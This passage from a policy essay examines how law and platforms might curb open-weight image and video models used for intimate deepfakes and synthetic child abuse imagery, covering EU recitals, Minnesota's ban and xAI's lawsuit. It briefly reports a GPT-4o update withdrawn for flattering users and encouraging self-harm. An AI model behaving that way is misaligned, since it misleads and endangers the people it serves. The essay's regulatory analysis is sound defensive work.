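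Hosting sites could do more, because the archive stores few files itself. For a quarter of its harmful models, it linked to copies on Hugging Face, and those copies came from just 424 accounts. Hugging Face relies heavily on users' reports, but four in five of the repositories (the folders that hold the files) had a missing or empty description, which left little to alert users or moderators.

Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes of the models they ban. As with exact hash matching for images, this would miss altered copies. Researchers can infer a variant's base model from its weights, which might help to find these copies but wouldn't show what someone had altered them to do. A site can't simply run a suspicious model to find out, because the test could produce illegal images.

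Some of the models are also offered through commercial services, where safeguards work. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 entries in the catalogues of two such services to models in their collection. Customers use the models over the internet, so the services can filter every prompt and picture, and a regulator can find the services.

A developer cannot withdraw a model from someone else's computer. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a safer successor, but users may not switch, as Stability AI learned with Stable Diffusion 2.

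Legal action is at least possible against people who keep spreading dangerous versions. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* concludes that someone who publishes a downloadable model can be liable in Germany for supporting a user's crime. Much depends on whether the publisher acted intentionally, and the model's purpose and any content moderation can affect that judgment.

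### The case for publishing weights

Tse and colleagues make a strong case for open models. Outsiders can examine the weights and check a developer's claims, and researchers can repeat each other's experiments. Smaller companies can compete without spending heavily on training, and communities can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to anyone.

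Z.AI co-wrote their framework and publishes open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But research on safeguards supports the point about scrutiny. The Pokémon test of a perfect filter and the comparison of 13 concept-erasure methods both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and required access to its weights, which outsiders rarely get for a closed model. Child-protection organisations benefit too, since they can run a downloaded classifier on abuse images that they could never upload to a commercial service.

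The privacy of running an open-weight model on one's own hardware protects offenders as well as patients. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Grok, a closed model, also caused enormous harm, but its owner was able to reduce the number of harmful images within days.

Some of these benefits don't depend on immediate, unrestricted release. Tse and colleagues suggest opening a model in stages, as Z.AI did with its language model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the weights last. The developer of an image generator could use the earlier stages to see what people try to make and retrain the model before publishing its weights. However, staged release delays the benefits of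 openness for most people, and it takes a larger share of a university laboratory's resources than of a large company's.

### When unprotected models are already available

A developer can object that safeguards on its next model are pointless because people can already use an older model without them. It helps to distinguish the total risk from all available models from the marginal risk that one more release adds. If existing models can do everything the new model can, just as easily, the new model's marginal risk is close to zero.

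Small increases from successive releases still add up. Suppose people make 10,000 fake nudes a week with existing models, and a new release would raise that by 3%. After ten such releases by different developers, the weekly figure would be about 13,400, although each developer had added at most about 400, which might look tolerable next to the total. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. But their own limits for suspending a release concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none covers sexual abuse imagery.

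The objection also assumes that people are content with old models, which the evidence doesn't support. Stable Diffusion 1 had been freely available for almost a year when Stability AI released SDXL in 2023. Yet among the models with a known base in Wang and colleagues' collection, 57% build on two families descended from SDXL, compared with 22% on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. Some makers of the SDXL-based models would have used the older model if necessary, so SDXL's release doesn't account for the full 57%, but it clearly had some effect.

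Marginal risk is highest when a model can do something new. The IWF recorded hardly any realistic AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 but thousands in 2025. An image generator from 2022 is a poor substitute for a video generator, so a developer that publishes the first open model with such an ability can't defend the release by arguing that people already have similar tools.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that extra effort deters casual users, and they cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone looking for a film has a legal alternative, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate doesn't. But many who make such fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them will give up if the first few attempts fail, though an experienced offender with a working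 model on his computer won't be affected.

A release condition can therefore reduce the harm from future models, mostly by stopping casual users, but only if developers take safeguards seriously before they publish. Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had disclosed about preventing intimate fakes. Five prohibited them in the licence, a ban that is nearly impossible to enforce. Two said they had filtered sexual content from the training data, one of them only in reply to an email. None mentioned releasing the model in stages, training it to resist tampering, or testing what it would produce after fine-tuning.

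## How strict should a legal minimum be, and whom should it bind?

A law could require developers of open video models to do more than prohibit abuse in a licence. Legislators would first have to decide whether to list the measures every developer must take or to set a general standard, such as "reasonable" safeguards, and let developers choose how to meet it.

A list of required safeguards is clear and easy to check, but it goes out of date. A list written in 2023 might well have included concept erasure, which was new then and has since proved unreliable. Developers can also satisfy the wording of a list without preventing misuse. Alibaba's claim to have filtered the training data for its Wan models would satisfy a rule that merely says "filter the data", yet people use those models disproportionately for sexual video.

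The EU chose a general standard for its ban on sexual abuse imagery. While lawmakers were still negotiating, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) objected that the drafts didn't explain which measures would be enough. Seck and Maier, members of the digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, accept that no safeguard can stop every abusive image. But they want providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims.

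The final law only partly adopts their position. Under *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material. A provider therefore needs evidence, but it still has to guess how much reduction is sufficient, and the recitals don't call for sharing the evidence with outsiders.

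Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the law, told Tech Policy Press in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* that platforms will have to install "robust safeguards, including prompt-level filters". That makes the standard sound more like a list of required measures, but the recitals give prompt filters only as one example of what a provider could do.

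Some of the vagueness may come from haste. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint paper in which several digital-rights groups call the harms "real and severe". The groups nevertheless criticise lawmakers for adding the bans to a proposal presented as technical simplification, when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. That procedure might have produced clearer wording, but it would probably have taken longer, and the Grok scandal had made delay hard to defend.

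### One small company under two kinds of law

A hypothetical group of eight people in Antwerp trains an image model for children's book illustrators. The group offers it through a website and also wants to publish the weights.

Suppose a law with a fixed list requires a company to run hash matching on its training data, remove sexual content from it, filter prompts and outputs, and add a watermark. The company asks a child-protection organisation for access to a hash list, downloads some classifiers and keeps dated records of every check. An inspector can read the records in an afternoon. The company can estimate the cost before it starts, and it never has to prove that the model can't produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If it publishes the weights, it can comply by including the filters in the same folder, even though anyone can delete them. However, the company would have no product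 if the list also required child filtering.

Under a general standard, the company must assess the risks of its own model. A model that is very good at drawing children needs more protection against nudity than one that draws kitchens, so its developer should probably remove sexual content more thoroughly than a list of required measures would demand. The company also needs evidence that the removal worked. It generally can't lawfully ask the model for CSAM, so it would check whether the model can draw nude adults and test the prompt filter with the generator disconnected. It would record any failures and how it fixed them. It also needs a way for people to report misuse and staff to act on the reports.

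If a little fine-tuning restores a model's ability to generate nudity, the company can't be sure that it may publish the weights. Under the recitals, a developer's duty to correct misuse can depend on how it distributes the model, including as open source, but the company's lawyer can't say whether fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification".

Markéta Gregorová, another MEP who worked on the law, expects the cost to be minimal for most AI providers because they already have such measures. That is plausible for Google. But if testing and legal advice cost €60,000 a year, the Antwerp company would spend 10% of its €600,000 turnover, while a company with €6 billion in turnover would spend 0.001%.

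EU product law has a compromise called the harmonised standard. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* discusses it as a way to make the Act's risk rules workable. Experts write detailed technical requirements, and authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law. A company can use other methods if it can show that they are good enough. The voluntary code on marking serves a similar purpose for watermarks, but the Antwerp company has little more than recitals and draft guidelines to follow on the ban on sexual imagery.

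The law could reasonably specify a few duties that are unlikely to become obsolete, such as hash matching, dated test records and a working complaints channel, and keep the general standard for everything else. A good list of required measures is hard to write mainly because developers have no shared benchmark that shows which measures work, so better evidence would settle much of this dispute.

### Approval before release or liability afterwards

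The Antwerp company might welcome an official test and approval of its model before release, since it would then know whether the model met the legal requirements. The stronger argument for acting early concerns victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, think tank researchers Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) complain that the EU's current rules take effect only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images themselves.

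In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One missed two months of work and used up her savings, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A court can award money for those losses, but it can't make the images disappear. The memorandum also cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made the images, which leaves them with nobody to sue except a company.

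An approval office would need a test and a pass mark, though, and neither exists for CSAM. Britain's planned scheme for authorised testers still has no regulations. An office would also have to repeat its tests whenever a developer changed the model. Honest companies would have to wait for approval, while the operators of nudify sites wouldn't apply for it. Approval makes much more sense for open-weight models, because a regulator can order a closed service to repair its filter after release but can't order anyone to repair a downloaded copy.

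Liability lets a company release first and pay later if its safeguards prove inadequate. Large companies take that risk seriously. The Minnesota memorandum reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok and other claims. Small operators have less reason to worry. If regulators manage to fine one in ten nudify sites, an operator with a turnover of €2 million can expect to lose at most €14,000, which is a tenth of the maximum EU fine and 0.7% of turnover. The operator may treat that as an ordinary business expense.

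The groups in this debate mostly want something between the two. Under Thorn's Safety by Design principles, developers should evaluate a model before release, but they decide for themselves whether it passes. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from AlgorithmWatch, proposes that providers test their safeguards regularly and be liable only if those safeguards are inadequate. A system would remain legal if people could bypass its protections only with considerable effort. Seck and Maier add outside testing, the best of these ideas because it doesn't rely on the company's own account.

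Evidence could show how much abuse a check before release would prevent, but it can't settle whether a company should have to prove that its product is safe or the state should have to prove that it isn't. Most countries put that burden on the company for medicines and on the state for books.

### Developers, apps and everyone in between

Michael McNamara, the MEP who led the Parliament's work on the law, says companies "must build safeguards into their systems", as Irish Legal News reports in *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. But several companies may be involved in supplying a model to the person who misuses it. A developer publishes the weights, a second company turns them into an app, a store offers the app, and a payment firm collects the money.

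Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want whoever removes a model's safeguards to be liable for the result. If an app maker strips them from an open model, the app maker should be liable and the original developer shouldn't. This is fair to a developer who can't supervise strangers. It helps victims only if somebody can find the app maker, and many nudify sites are anonymous or outside the EU.

Shultz and colleagues therefore want to require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars to check their customers. These firms could also be liable for failing to prevent abuse. In September 2026, the researchers searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. They found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

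That total combines several kinds of finding. The search found manipulated sexual images of eight MEPs, all women, that were still online. Another category, with 22 MEPs, consisted of "gateway" pages that put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. These pages support the case for wider duties better than the total does, because the people who run them may never have built a generator, and a rule for model developers would then not apply to them.

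Search engines are the easiest companies to add to those the law binds. Authorities seized one deepfake site in June, but Google still returned results from it for ten MEPs in late September. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. This would restrict almost no lawful speech, because an authority has already acted and the site is gone.

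Imposing a duty on payment firms requires more care. A card company earns little from one small customer but could lose a lot through a fine, so it may drop lawful adult businesses along with nudify sites. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people, including those with harmless likenesses as well as sexual ones. A duty to cut off services named by a regulator would do less damage than a general duty to watch for suspicious customers.

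Child-protection organisations have reason to want all of these duties at once. INHOPE considers it important that responsibility now extends beyond offenders to the providers of AI systems. It also warns that banning a system doesn't remove images already in circulation, so hotlines and hosts still have to take them down.

### Should small or open developers get easier rules?

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized shouldn't get lighter treatment when they engage in prohibited practices. The paper also warns that a badly drafted nudification ban could affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models.

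Rules on prevention should not exempt small companies, since that would exempt much of the nudify industry. A threshold based on a model's capability wouldn't work either, because an old, modest model can still produce a convincing fake nude. Seck and Maier describe how such a threshold failed under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's rules on such risks apply only to the most capable models, and even their providers can decide whether to assess the risk of intimate imagery at all. Exempting small companies matters less for marking, because a generator with a thousand users adds few unmarked pictures. California's threshold of a million users therefore does limited harm.

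Open-source developers have a better claim to special treatment, because they can't monitor users or withdraw copies. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's open-source exemptions but says they are "not blank cheques". AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* asks lawmakers not to put every image tool under "general suspicion".

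The recitals apply the same ban to everyone but adjust what counts as reasonable. For instance, a closed service can follow up on misuse by its users, while an open developer may only be able to warn people and publish a safer version. This seems right in principle, but it leaves open developers with the most uncertainty, and they often have the least money for lawyers.

Providers outside the EU face an added burden. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that the AI Act as a whole could be "an open-ended risk" for them, including small ones, because they can't control where their output ends up. Some also have to appoint a representative in the EU. A small developer in Canada might decide not to serve European customers as a result.

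Researchers could measure how much abuse comes from models made by small or open developers, and how many developers leave a market because of the rules. People who agreed on those numbers could still disagree about how much harm to accept for the sake of openness.

### What lawful users lose

The dispute over free speech has gone furthest in Minnesota, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first American state to ban nudification technology. The bill passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation.

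In July 2026, days before the law took effect, xAI sued. The company argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad, banning too much lawful speech. The state replies that any free-speech rights at stake belong to xAI's users, and that the company can adjust its tool to comply. It adds that xAI concedes the state has a compelling interest in blocking such images.

On 4 September, a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. A temporary block doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

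Minnesota defines nudifying as realistically showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture didn't show. The definition doesn't mention consent. EU lawmakers drew their ban more narrowly, and they cite its narrowness to defend it as a justified limit on free expression. The recitals allow for mammograms, anatomical simulations, virtual fitting rooms and art that doesn't realistically show a real person's intimate parts.

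Software distinguishes abusive requests from harmless ones less precisely than the recitals do. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A stricter filter setting raises the share of abusive requests it blocks from 95% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 0.5% to 3%. The service now blocks 40 more abusive requests a day and about 25,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 620 for each abusive request. Some of the people it refuses will be doctors or painters, and one may be an Antwerp customer illustrating a toddler's bath time. Testing can establish this ratio, but whether the trade-off is acceptable is a question of values. Someone whose classmates have shared a fake nude of her may well answer it differently from someone who sells swimwear.

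Seck and Maier urge lawmakers to be realistic about this loss of lawful content. They also point out that many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis may fall outside the EU ban, although such pictures can cause great harm. A ban that covered them would protect more victims but put more ordinary pictures at risk.

Digital-rights groups disagree about consent. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want apps to get people's consent before editing pictures of them, with exceptions for art and satire. Seck and Maier worry about the checks this would require, especially for sex workers. A tick box collects no information about the person in the picture, but it doesn't prove that they consented. A passport check is stronger evidence, but it may create a database that links performers' legal names to their intimate images. The recitals limit this problem by calling for reliable proof of consent only from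 systems intended for making intimate images of real people.

Traceable marks raise a similar conflict. California requires a unique identifier in each hidden mark. If a provider links that identifier to the user's account, police could trace an abuse image to its maker, but a government could also trace a satirical picture of its president. Fact-checkers don't need the identifier, since they only want to know whether AI made the picture. Leaving it out would protect anonymous satirists but make some offenders harder to find.
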